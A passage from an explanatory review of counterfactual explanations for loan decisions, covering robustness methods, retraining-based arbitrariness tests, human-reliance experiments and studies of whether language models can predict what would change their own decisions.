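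RobX first checks how stable the model's prediction is around that point. It draws 1,000 random points nearby, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, and computes the probability of repayment at each. The stability score is the average of these probabilities minus their standard deviation. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains that this score favours points where the model's output is high and penalises those where it varies a lot. At A's flip point the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the stability score is 0.44.

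Suppose the lender requires a stability score of 0.80. Since the flip point fails this test, RobX searches for a nearby past customer whom the model approves and whose finances pass it. Say the nearest has an income of 1.0, average debt and a score of 0.85. RobX then moves from the flip point towards this customer in small steps, repeating the test after each one. If each step covers a tenth of the distance, the score is 0.79 after eight steps and 0.82 after nine, so the search stops there. The letter now gives A a target income of 0.90 with average debt.

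In *Don't Explain Noise* (2022), the researchers wrote their own version of RobX because they could not find a public one. The published instructions did not produce evenly spaced steps, so the researchers corrected what they took to be a typo.

A RobX stability score of 0.80 does not mean that the changed decision has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a change of model. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zięba and Stefanowski, 2026) criticises RobX for this and for relying on a well-calibrated model. If the lender's weights were three times as large, for example, the boundary would be in the same place but RobX would stop after four steps instead of nine. The advice would be easier to follow but less safe, only because the model was overconfident.

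Their own method averages the probabilities that a group of retrained models gives each training example, then trains a generative model to learn what examples look like at each level of that average. The user sets a minimum average, and the search looks for a close, realistic counterfactual that meets it. They describe the minimum as the share of models that should agree, but an average probability is not quite the same thing. If ten models all give a counterfactual a probability of 0.6, they agree completely, but the counterfactual would still fail a minimum of 0.8.

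### Safer advice hides a close decision

RobX increases the distance from A to the counterfactual from 0.08 to 1.0. If it starts from B's closest flip point and uses the same past customer, it gives B almost exactly the same target as A, an income of 0.90 and average debt. That target is 1.8 from B, whose closest flip point was 1.0 away. As with counterfactuals that must reach a 0.90 probability of repayment, a reader can no longer tell from the distances that only A's refusal was narrow.

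The lender can avoid this problem by reporting both the closest flip point, which shows A how narrow the refusal was, and the robust counterfactual, which is a better target for someone who plans to reapply. If the letter gives only the robust counterfactual, A may wrongly conclude that the refusal was clear, whereas with only the flip point, A may spend a year reaching a target that is no longer enough for approval under the next model.

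### What the guarantees cover

APΔS's guarantee covers only small parameter changes, so its poor results under new initialisations do not contradict it. Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated the size of those changes by briefly updating each network with new data. On the breast cancer data, the largest change in any parameter was about 0.0075. When they trained new networks from different starting values, the figure was more than 80 times as large, although such networks can make very similar predictions. In a small test that allowed for changes this large, APΔS found no counterfactuals.

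BetaRCE's guarantee covers a range of retrained models that the user chooses. In these experiments, it required 95 per cent confidence that a counterfactual would survive at least 90 per cent of such models. With a sample of 32 models and no prior evidence either way, this means all 32 must classify the counterfactual as approved. If the lender later switches to a type of model that was not in the sample, the guarantee no longer applies.

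Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require a counterfactual to have a high average probability over many plausible settings of a network's parameters, and a low variance between them. If the average is at least 1 − δ before an update, they prove that afterwards it is at least

(1 − δ) − 2√(D/2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of parameters and the old one, a measure of how much the update changed the model. In one example, they increased the share of the breast cancer data used for training from 95 to 96 per cent. D was 0.00033, and a counterfactual that started at 0.998 was certain to stay above 0.972.

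The lender cannot know D until it has updated the model, so it cannot promise A that the advice will work. It could promise that the advice will work if D stays below a stated limit, which is about 0.10 for a counterfactual that starts at 0.95 when the decision threshold is 0.5. But A cannot judge how likely D is to exceed that limit.

### How explanations shift as data get noisier

A retrained model may also give A a different counterfactual. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Christodoulou and Sun (2026) generated about 100,000 counterfactuals using six synthetic and three real datasets, four kinds of model and four methods for finding counterfactuals. They added noise to the data in stages, retrained the models at each stage, and measured how far each person's counterfactual moved from its position at the lowest noise level.

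On two synthetic datasets, with 10 and 40 features, a 25 per cent fall in accuracy doubled or tripled this shift in the counterfactuals. The shift levelled off once accuracy had dropped to about 0.7. No combination of model and method was always the most stable. On a large credit dataset, random forests were among the most accurate models at high noise levels, but their counterfactuals moved further than those of the alternatives.

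Christodoulou and Sun also compared people whom the model had wrongly refused with those it had rightly refused, and their results suggest that an unstable explanation is poor evidence that a refusal was wrong. For logistic regression, the shifts were very similar in the two groups. Random forests showed no significant differences, except on one dataset where one method was the most stable only for the rightly refused. For neural networks, some methods ranked differently in the two groups, but not in a consistent direction.

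One example is a 28-year-old local government employee whom a model wrongly predicted to earn no more than $50,000 a year. At four increasing noise levels, the counterfactuals set the person's capital gains at $40,640, $61,569, $82,140 and $81,960, and their age at 25, 25, 61 and 19. The model's accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent over the same range.

The method in this example, DiCE, used a random search, which may explain much of the variation. On the simplest synthetic dataset, the median shift for ordinary logistic regression at low noise was 0.82 with DiCE but no more than 0.04 with the other methods. A lender using DiCE might therefore blame its model for variation caused by the search. Christodoulou and Sun also did not test whether the old counterfactuals still worked after retraining, which they can do even when a person's closest counterfactual has moved a long way.

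### Retraining the model to test the original decision

The direct way to test whether A's refusal depends on the choice of model is to retrain the model many times and count how many versions approve the unchanged application. This needs no counterfactual or measure of distance.

The lender has to decide what to vary when it retrains the model. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) keeps the training data and the application fixed and varies only the randomness in training. That suits methods that add random noise to protect people's data. But if the lender uses ordinary logistic regression, retraining on the same data normally gives the same weights, so the lender would see no disagreement even if a slightly different set of past customers would have changed the decision. It should therefore resample its records as well, and leave out any retrained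 model that is clearly less accurate than the original.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) summarises the results as self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. If a out of n models approve and r refuse, this is

1 − 2ar / (n(n − 1))

If 2 of 100 models approve A, self-consistency is 0.96. If 35 of 100 approve the applicant with the unusually high income and debt, it is 0.54, only slightly above the 0.5 that coin tosses would give. The lender could set a minimum self-consistency and abstain on applicants who fall below it. Reported self-consistency would then rise because the calculation counts an abstention as agreeing with both answers, so the lender should also report how often it abstains.

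A hundred models give only a rough estimate of the approval rate. A true rate of 35 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and even if none of the hundred approves B, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Marx and colleagues warn that a sample can also miss competing models altogether. For linear models, they instead search for the most accurate model that reverses a particular person's decision. If its error rate is within the tolerance, a model flip exists. This shows whether any competing model would approve A, while repeated retraining estimates how often such models would.

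Neither test shows whether the refusal was a mistake. All ten of the lender's earlier retrained models would refuse applicant C, although 45 in 100 people like C repay. Five of those models would refuse applicant D and five would approve, so the retraining test flags D but not C. The test would also miss an unjustified deduction for being born abroad if every retrained model learned it from the same records.

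It is still unclear how well distance to a counterfactual predicts the result of the retraining test in real lending data. Researchers could help answer this by counting how many of Kostrzewa and Zięba's changed models reverse each original refusal and comparing the counts with a reliable measure of distance to the boundary.

A lender whose models often disagree can use the majority decision, but it then has to choose which counterfactual to give. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, describe an unemployed 33-year-old with a low credit rating who applies for a loan. Two of the bank's three models reject the application, so the majority decision is to refuse it. A counterfactual computed for one of those two models may not change the other's decision, and the third provides none because it already approves the loan.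 Jiang, Rago and colleagues propose choosing the decision and the counterfactual together, so that the counterfactual also works for the models that support the decision.

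## Whether people shown counterfactuals notice doubtful outputs

A lender that can identify its doubtful decisions still needs someone to act on them. Ideally, a loan officer who reviews each refusal alongside its closest counterfactual would look harder at A's narrow refusal than at B's clear one. Experiments on whether people do this have had mixed results, partly because researchers have measured different things.

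### Four outcomes that can come apart

A loan officer who understands the lender's model can predict its decisions, for example that it would approve A if A had an average income. An officer who notices the model's uncertainty recognises that its prediction for A is less certain than its prediction for B. An officer with calibrated trust relies on the model more where it is more accurate. An officer who rejects the model's wrong answers overrules its refusals of applicants who would have repaid and lets its other refusals stand.

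A loan officer can notice that a prediction is uncertain without being able to tell whether it is wrong. For example, the officer may know that 45 of 100 applicants like A would repay, but not which 45. To identify them, the officer needs information that the model lacked or misused. A counterfactual can help by prompting the officer to look for that information, or by showing that the model relies on something absurd.

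*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely on a system appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Counting how often people agree with a system does not measure this, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well without using any judgement.

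### Cases where the model was unsure

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested understanding, awareness of uncertainty and calibrated trust separately. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 to predict whether the main tree species in an area was spruce or fir. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. A control group saw no explanation. The others saw the importance of each feature, its contribution to the prediction, similar past cases or a counterfactual. Each person judged 32 cases, some with high model confidence and some with low.

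In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, how well explanations worked depended heavily on participants' knowledge of the subject. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. On the reoffending task, showing each feature's contribution achieved more of the aims than the other explanations did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. A longer article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, draws similar conclusions about unfamiliar tasks and feature contributions from three experiments with models of different complexity.

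These large randomised experiments are evidence against the idea that people naturally take a close counterfactual as a warning. They are not decisive, because Wang and Yin varied the model's confidence, not the distance to the counterfactual. Confidence and distance match in a model like the lender's, but not in every model.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, also studied reoffending. Their 559 participants each rated 30 defendants' risk from 0 to 10. Some saw only the defendant's profile, some also saw the model's score, and others saw the score with an explanation. The counterfactual groups saw three altered versions of the profile that would have moved the score across the line between 5 and 6. Counterfactuals and feature-based explanations each had some benefits, but neither improved all three of the qualities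 measured in people's predictions, which were accuracy, fairness and reliability.

In this experiment, the score itself showed whether a case was close to the threshold, since a 6 is nearer to it than a 9. The counterfactuals were a poor guide to closeness because the program, DiCE, generated them at random instead of searching for the nearest. A defendant with a 6 could therefore get a more distant counterfactual than a defendant with a 9.

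### Counterfactuals that change only the confidence

An ordinary counterfactual leaves people to guess the model's confidence from a distance. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, explain the confidence directly. With two classes, they define it as the gap between the two probabilities:

U(x) = |P(x) − (1 − P(x))| = |2P(x) − 1|

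This is 0 at even odds and 1 at certainty. A's refusal has a confidence of 0.10 and B's has 0.85.

Their program looks for the input x' closest to x that meets three conditions. The model's confidence in its decision on x' must be above (or below) a chosen level T, the decision must be the same as for x, and x' must differ from x. Without the last condition, the program could return x itself when x already meets the confidence requirement.

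The program could explain why the lender's model is so confident about B by finding the closest applicant whom the model refuses with a confidence below 0.5. That applicant must have a repayment probability above 0.25, which corresponds to a score above −1.10, and is 0.56 from B in a straight line. The program could explain why the model is unsure about A by finding the closest applicant whom the model refuses with a confidence above 0.5, who is 0.36 from A in the direction away from approval. Unlike a CLUE, such a counterfactual never changes the decision.

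Le and colleagues give an example from census data. A model predicts with 91.5 per cent confidence that a 34-year-old service worker, divorced or widowed, earns less than $50,000. If the person were married, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 43.6 per cent. The program can show such alternatives in a table or plot how confidence changes with one feature.

Le and colleagues recruited 180 people online to test both formats. Half saw the census data and half saw data on employees who might leave their jobs. Within each half, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw tables and 30 saw graphs. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and scored 0 if they said they did not have enough information.

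Both kinds of explanation improved performance. With the census data, the effect sizes were 0.41 for tables and 0.62 for graphs. With the employee data, they were 0.85 for tables and 0.87 for graphs. Trust also rose in all four groups that saw explanations. Graphs produced more trust and satisfaction than tables with the census data but not with the employee data.

This is good evidence that people can learn when a model will be confident. The counterfactuals may not be the only cause, though, because the control group saw the model's predictions without any information about confidence. A group that saw only the confidence scores would have been a better comparison.

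The rise in trust is harder to interpret because Le and colleagues asked about trust in the model as a whole and never had participants decide whether a prediction was right. An explanation that shows the model is unsure about a prediction should make people trust that prediction less, even if they come to trust the model more in general.

People also misread both the tables and the graphs. In *Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Le (2023) reports that people who saw tables looked for the example most like the case in question and overlooked the steady relationship between a feature and the model's confidence. Those who saw graphs were unwilling to extend the trend beyond the values shown.

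### Right and wrong advice

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested whether counterfactuals help people resist wrong outputs. Seven therapists and ten laypeople used an AI system to assess how well stroke survivors moved. Every participant saw both the importance of features such as joint angles and counterfactuals showing how an abnormal movement would have to change to count as normal. Lee and Chew expected people to examine an output more critically if they had to think through such a change.

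In a summary of the study, Lee reports that participants did better with either counterfactual or feature importance explanations than working alone when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. However, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21 per cent compared with feature importance. The table shows how much wrong outputs lowered participants' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

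| Participants | Loss with feature importance | Loss with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |

The therapists probably did better because they could judge whether the suggested change in movement made sense. Both groups rated counterfactuals lower for trust, usefulness, ease and willingness to use the system, even though counterfactuals protected them better. With only 17 participants, these figures are imprecise, and they do not show whether closer counterfactuals made people more cautious.

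Other experiments suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide to what protects them from wrong predictions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people dealt with wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem instead of just accepting the AI's answer. In a task about reducing the carbohydrates in meals, cognitive forcing helped people more than ordinary explanations did when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI did better still on those cases.

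A plain probability may work at least as well as a longer explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the model's probabilities agreed with 75.8 per cent of its correct predictions and recovered from 37.5 per cent of its wrong ones. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2 per cent and recovered from 16.2 per cent. If everyone who failed to recover had accepted the wrong prediction, the explanation group accepted right and wrong predictions almost equally often, at 84.2 and 83.8 per cent. The probability group distinguished between them better, accepting 75.8 per cent of right predictions and 62.5 per cent of wrong ones. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but tests of counterfactuals should include a group that sees only probabilities.

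### When lower trust is the right response

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, tested the effect of showing people a nearest unlike neighbour. Their 89 participants used a system that predicts from a person's pub visit whether they are over the drink-driving limit. Each participant saw 12 cases. The researchers chose cases so that the system would be wrong about roughly half, but did not tell participants which.

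The system always showed the most similar past case. Sometimes it added a table or a written summary of the similarities, and sometimes it added the most similar case with the opposite outcome. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

Gates and colleagues found that adding the unlike neighbour to the most similar case lowered the average rating for convincingness by about 0.30 points and for trust by about 0.26. The rating for good information fell by about 0.25 once they adjusted for wrong predictions and for how similar the cases were. They had expected the unlike neighbour to help people see how far the most similar case applied.

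The researchers describe these effects as detrimental, but lower trust may have been appropriate for these 12 cases. The system got half of them wrong, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, yet the average trust ratings were on the positive side of the scale for every kind of explanation. The system might deserve more trust on future cases, because the researchers deliberately included many that it got wrong.

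For the unlike neighbour to work as a warning, trust has to fall more for wrong predictions than for right ones. These invented ratings show three ways in which average trust could fall by the same amount:

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the unlike neighbour | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| With it: trust falls equally | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| With it: trust falls only for wrong predictions | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
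| With it: trust falls only for right predictions | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Gates and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these patterns. They found that wrong predictions affected all three ratings, and suspect the ratings fell, but they only adjusted for whether a prediction was wrong. They did not test whether the unlike neighbour affected ratings differently for right and wrong predictions.

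There is some evidence that counterfactuals can help people notice doubtful outputs. Gates and colleagues report that a 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues found that opposing cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 501 people judged mushrooms with help from an AI system. The explanations seemed especially effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. Similar examples were the most helpful explanations overall.

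A system can also warn only people who seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a system that showed users an argument against its own answer only when their trust was at least 8 out of 10. This reduced both over-reliance and the total of over- and under-reliance.

### Information that people add for themselves

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree. The explanations were of four kinds: the structure of the model, a picture of its decision surface, a counterfactual and the importance of each feature. For each kind, participants judged one statement about information the explanation contained and another about information it did not, and rated their confidence in their answers.

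People were better at recognising what an explanation contained than what it left out. Feature importance and pictures of the decision surface were the easiest to understand but misled people the most. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less misleading. Participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who assumes that the features changed in a counterfactual are the most important ones. Someone who concludes from a £50 gap that a refusal was probably a mistake is similarly adding information to the counterfactual. Researchers could test this with the same method, by asking people whether a close counterfactual shows that a decision is likely to be wrong. If the pattern of confidence holds, the officers who were most certain that the answer is yes would be the ones who had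 misunderstood the counterfactual.

### Changes that people can recognise

The closest counterfactual may also differ greatly from the comparison a person would make. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked computer science students to edit images so that a neural network would classify them correctly. Forty-two students edited 50 handwritten digits, and five others edited 30 quick drawings. The researchers then compared these edits with the output of four programs.

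The students changed the digits much more than three of the programs did. Half of the 42 students were told to make the smallest possible changes, but even their edits were larger than those from the programs that look for small changes. The network also classified the students' digits with much higher confidence. Over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, their average probability was 0.94, compared with 0.62 for images from a method that minimises the change.

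The network had mistaken one drawing of a helicopter for a mushroom. The students added rotor blades, while the programs made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels. In a loan application, the equivalent of adding rotor blades might be adding a steady payment history, which would make the application clearly good instead of barely acceptable. A close counterfactual may accurately show how near a case is to the threshold without helping a person judge the case.

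This study does not show whether people notice errors, because the researchers told the students that each image was misclassified and gave them the correct label. Delaney and colleagues also review two studies that are more relevant. In one, 1,150 people made drawings for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier was wrong, examples from the class it had chosen improved people's understanding, but examples from other classes did not. In the other, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's knowledge of insulin treatment, and people followed an app's advice even when it was incorrect.

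Results were better when the counterfactuals were easier to interpret. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people tried to tell a flawed game-playing agent from a normal one. Those who saw computer-generated counterfactual situations succeeded far more often than those who saw the nearest real situations from recorded games. Some of the recorded situations were not very close, and participants often called them confusing. But people who can recognise that an agent has a general flaw may not be able to spot which of its outputs are wrong.

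### Single values and ranges

A counterfactual can also give a range of values for each feature. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such ranges with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. Participants saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges.

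For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction and any explanation before estimating the price. For the next 20, they estimated both the price and the model's prediction before seeing either. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model, knowing that larger errors would reduce their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

People who saw ranges made smaller errors on the first 20 houses than the control group. They also left the estimate to the model more often at the end, although this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Single counterfactuals had no significant effect on either measure. However, the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that ranges work better than single counterfactuals is weak. No explanation made people significantly better at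 predicting the model's output for a new house.

Relying on the model was sensible on average, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, which they acknowledge would be necessary to test whether people's trust was warranted.

Each counterfactual in this study showed what would have lowered a house's predicted price by 50,000. If a small change to the house was enough, the prediction was sensitive to that change. But the counterfactuals could not have warned anyone about a close decision, because a price estimate has no decision threshold.

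### Varying the true margin

These studies provide good evidence that some counterfactuals help people understand a model, but limited evidence that they help people resist wrong outputs. They do not establish that people become more doubtful when a counterfactual is closer, or that such doubt would be justified, because almost none varied the true margin. Wang and Yin came closest to varying it, by using cases with low and high confidence. Lee and Chew compared right with wrong outputs, and Gates and colleagues chose cases by their similarity to the nearest neighbour rather than to the nearest unlike neighbour.

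A better experiment could use loans granted in the past, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. The researchers would run a model on the original applications and sort its decisions into four groups, by whether each was near the threshold and whether it was right. Loan officers would see the decisions alone, with a calibrated probability, with the closest counterfactual, or with both. The search method would have to guarantee that it found the closest counterfactual.

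Each officer would predict the model's decisions on new applications, estimate the chance that each decision was wrong, and choose whether to overrule it. The researchers could then measure all four outcomes separately. They should also give some officers facts the model did not have, such as payment history.

The experiment should include thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.90. At 0.5, close decisions are wrong more often than clear ones, so officers who distrust every close decision would seem good at spotting errors. At 0.90, a narrow refusal is much more likely to be wrong than a narrow approval, so officers who doubted both equally would be reacting to closeness rather than to the chance of error.

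Some officers should also see a more distant counterfactual for the same application, such as one designed to stay valid after the model is retrained. The true margin would be the same, so if these officers had fewer doubts, the different explanation would be the cause.

The experiment would need to be much larger than Lee and Chew's. The researchers would need about 350 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of wrong decisions that officers overrule. They would need roughly twice as many per group to detect a 10-percentage-point difference between the effects on wrong and right decisions.

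If counterfactuals work as a warning, officers who see them will overrule more wrong decisions without a similar rise in right decisions overruled. They should also do this better than officers who see only a probability. If they overrule more of both, the counterfactuals have only made them less trusting.

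## Whether language models know what would change their own decisions

A loan officer who assesses applications with a large language model can ask it what would have changed a refusal. The answer may read like any other counterfactual explanation, but there is less evidence behind it. A search program runs the model on changed applications until the decision changes, so a valid counterfactual records a decision the model made. A language model that answers the officer's question has usually not judged the changed application, so its answer is a prediction about its own behaviour and may be false.

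Researchers call these answers self-generated counterfactual explanations. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how often these explanations are valid and how close they come to the smallest change that would have changed the model's decision.

### A test with a known boundary

For most text, nobody can find the closest input that would change a model's decision, because there are too many possible texts to try. Mayne and colleagues therefore described cases with only two to four features, each with a limited set of values. In one task, a model judged from age and education whether a US resident earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible people. In another, it judged whether each of 1,600 houses cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors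 it had. In the third, it judged whether each of 1,936 patients had heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

Each of seven language models judged every case, which gave the researchers a complete record of its decisions. The test was whether the model could predict those decisions, so it did not matter whether they were right.

After each decision, the researchers asked the model to revise the case so that it would have given the opposite answer. In one version of the request they allowed any change, and in the other they asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer and explained how to measure it. They then looked up the revised case on the map.

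They used Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. Floor areas ran from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so removing 500 square feet is a change of 500/9,500, or 0.053. The other three features stay the same, so the distance is 0.053/4 = 0.013. Two houses at opposite ends of every feature's range are 1 apart.

Validity is the share of all cases for which the model's counterfactual changed its decision. For a valid counterfactual x' to a case x, the excess distance is

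d(x, x') − d(x, x*)

where x* is the closest input that would have changed the decision. If x* is 0.05 away and the model proposes a change of 0.47, the excess distance is 0.42. Exact match is the share of all cases for which the model found a closest valid counterfactual.

### Large changes that worked and small ones that failed

These are the averages for the seven models:

| Task | Request | Validity | Excess distance | Exact match |
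|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When the models could make any change, they nearly always changed the decision, but they altered the inputs much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 had a validity of 100 per cent on all three tasks, with excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. These answers were valid but contained almost no information about the original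 house.

When the models were asked to make the smallest change, most of their changes were too small to change their decisions. The highest validity on any task was 67 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income, and no model got above 41 per cent on either of the other tasks. Across all three tasks, the request raised the share of answers that exactly matched the closest counterfactual from 2.9 to only 14.9 per cent.

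The low excess distances for the smallest changes make the results look a little better than they are, because they exclude every change that failed. A very small change tends to work only if the case was already near the boundary.

### Possible causes of the failures

The pattern held when Mayne and colleagues tried three other distance measures with Llama 3.3 70B, including one based on similarity of meaning. The model's answers were always valid when it could make any change, but fewer than 13 per cent were valid when it was asked for the smallest change. Rewording each request in twenty ways made little difference, and neither did raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, from 0 to 1.

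Unstable decision boundaries explain few of the models' failures. When the researchers put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50. Its decisions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. Borderline cases lie in that band, so the wording alone may change the decision on them.

Newer models also seem fairly stable overall. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of differently worded moral questions. Each family gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and a model with high average agreement could still change its verdict often in the closest cases.

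Poor arithmetic explains at most some of the failures. When Mayne and colleagues asked which of four houses was closest to a given house, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98 per cent of the time. The other four models scored between 58 and 72 per cent.

A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own decisions. Thirty reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B contained general remarks about what makes houses expensive, but no attempt to work out how the model itself would judge the revised house. Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan that required it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. They point out that standard training does not reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

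### How self-reports distort the margin

When a language model is wrong about what would change its decision, it can mislead someone who uses the size of the change to judge how close the decision was. If the model gives a larger change than necessary, a borderline decision looks secure, and if it gives a small change that would not have worked, the decision looks closer to the threshold than it was.

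Suppose a language model makes the lender's decisions by following the lender's formula, with some randomness near the threshold. The officer asks what would have got applicant A approved, and the model answers with an income 1.5 above average and a debt 1.0 below. That is 1.89 away from A, although A's true distance from the boundary is 0.08. The officer then asks for the smallest change that would have got B approved. The model proposes raising B's income from −0.8 to −0.7 and lowering B's debt from 0.6 to 0.5, a distance of 0.14. From these answers, the officer would conclude that B narrowly missed approval and A was far from it.

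The officer can correct this by running the model again on each proposed application. If a change works, the officer can halve it repeatedly to see how much of it was necessary. These are invented results for 20 runs of each application:

| Application | (Income, debt) | Distance from original | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | (−0.1, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| A, model's answer | (1.5, −1.0) | 1.89 | 20 |
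| A, answer halved three times | (0.1, −0.125) | 0.24 | 17 |
| B, original | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| B, model's "smallest change" | (−0.7, 0.5) | 0.14 | 0 |
| B, same target as A | (1.5, −1.0) | 2.80 | 20 |
| B, that change halved once | (0.35, −0.2) | 1.40 | 20 |
| B, that change halved twice | (−0.225, 0.2) | 0.70 | 1 |

The tests show that A, not B, is closer to approval. An eighth of the change that the model named for A is enough for approval in most runs, while B needs a much larger change in the same direction, and the small change proposed for B has no effect. The six approvals of A's original application show that its refusal depended partly on chance.

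The halving method tests only one direction, so it can miss a closer flip point and overestimate the distance. B was approved in none of the 20 runs, but its true approval rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

### Why the test needs a fresh context

The officer should run each test in a new conversation, without the original application or decision, because earlier text can influence the answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) measured how strong this influence can be. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The researchers recorded the log-odds of a "yes", the same scale as the lender's score.

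When told a person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 gave answers that differed by an average of 3.85 points from those it gave without these details. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it did not know them, the difference grew to 9.24 points. The difference was still 7.25 points when the conversation included a rewritten version without these details and the model was told to consider only that version. The Qwen model showed the same pattern, with differences of 1.34, 5.46 and 3.81 points.

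Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a copy of themselves that had not seen the conversation. The copy's answer cannot depend on race or gender if the question leaves them out. But GPT-4.1 used this option in only 35 per cent of cases when asked what it would have decided without that information, and 18 per cent of its questions still contained gendered pronouns. It is therefore safer for the officer to write the test application than to have the model write it.

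The officer also needs to compare repeated runs of the changed application with repeated runs of the original. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 explanations of a program. After the researchers renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They count a change as effective if the rate shifts by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it shifts by 15 or less. By this standard, the halved change for A is effective and the small change for B is not.

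At a temperature of 0, the same prompt will usually produce the same answer, so the officer should also vary the wording while keeping the facts the same.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Mayne and colleagues tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, which have since been replaced by much more capable ones. None of the following studies repeats the test with a complete map of a newer model's decisions, so it is unclear how well current models can find their closest counterfactuals.

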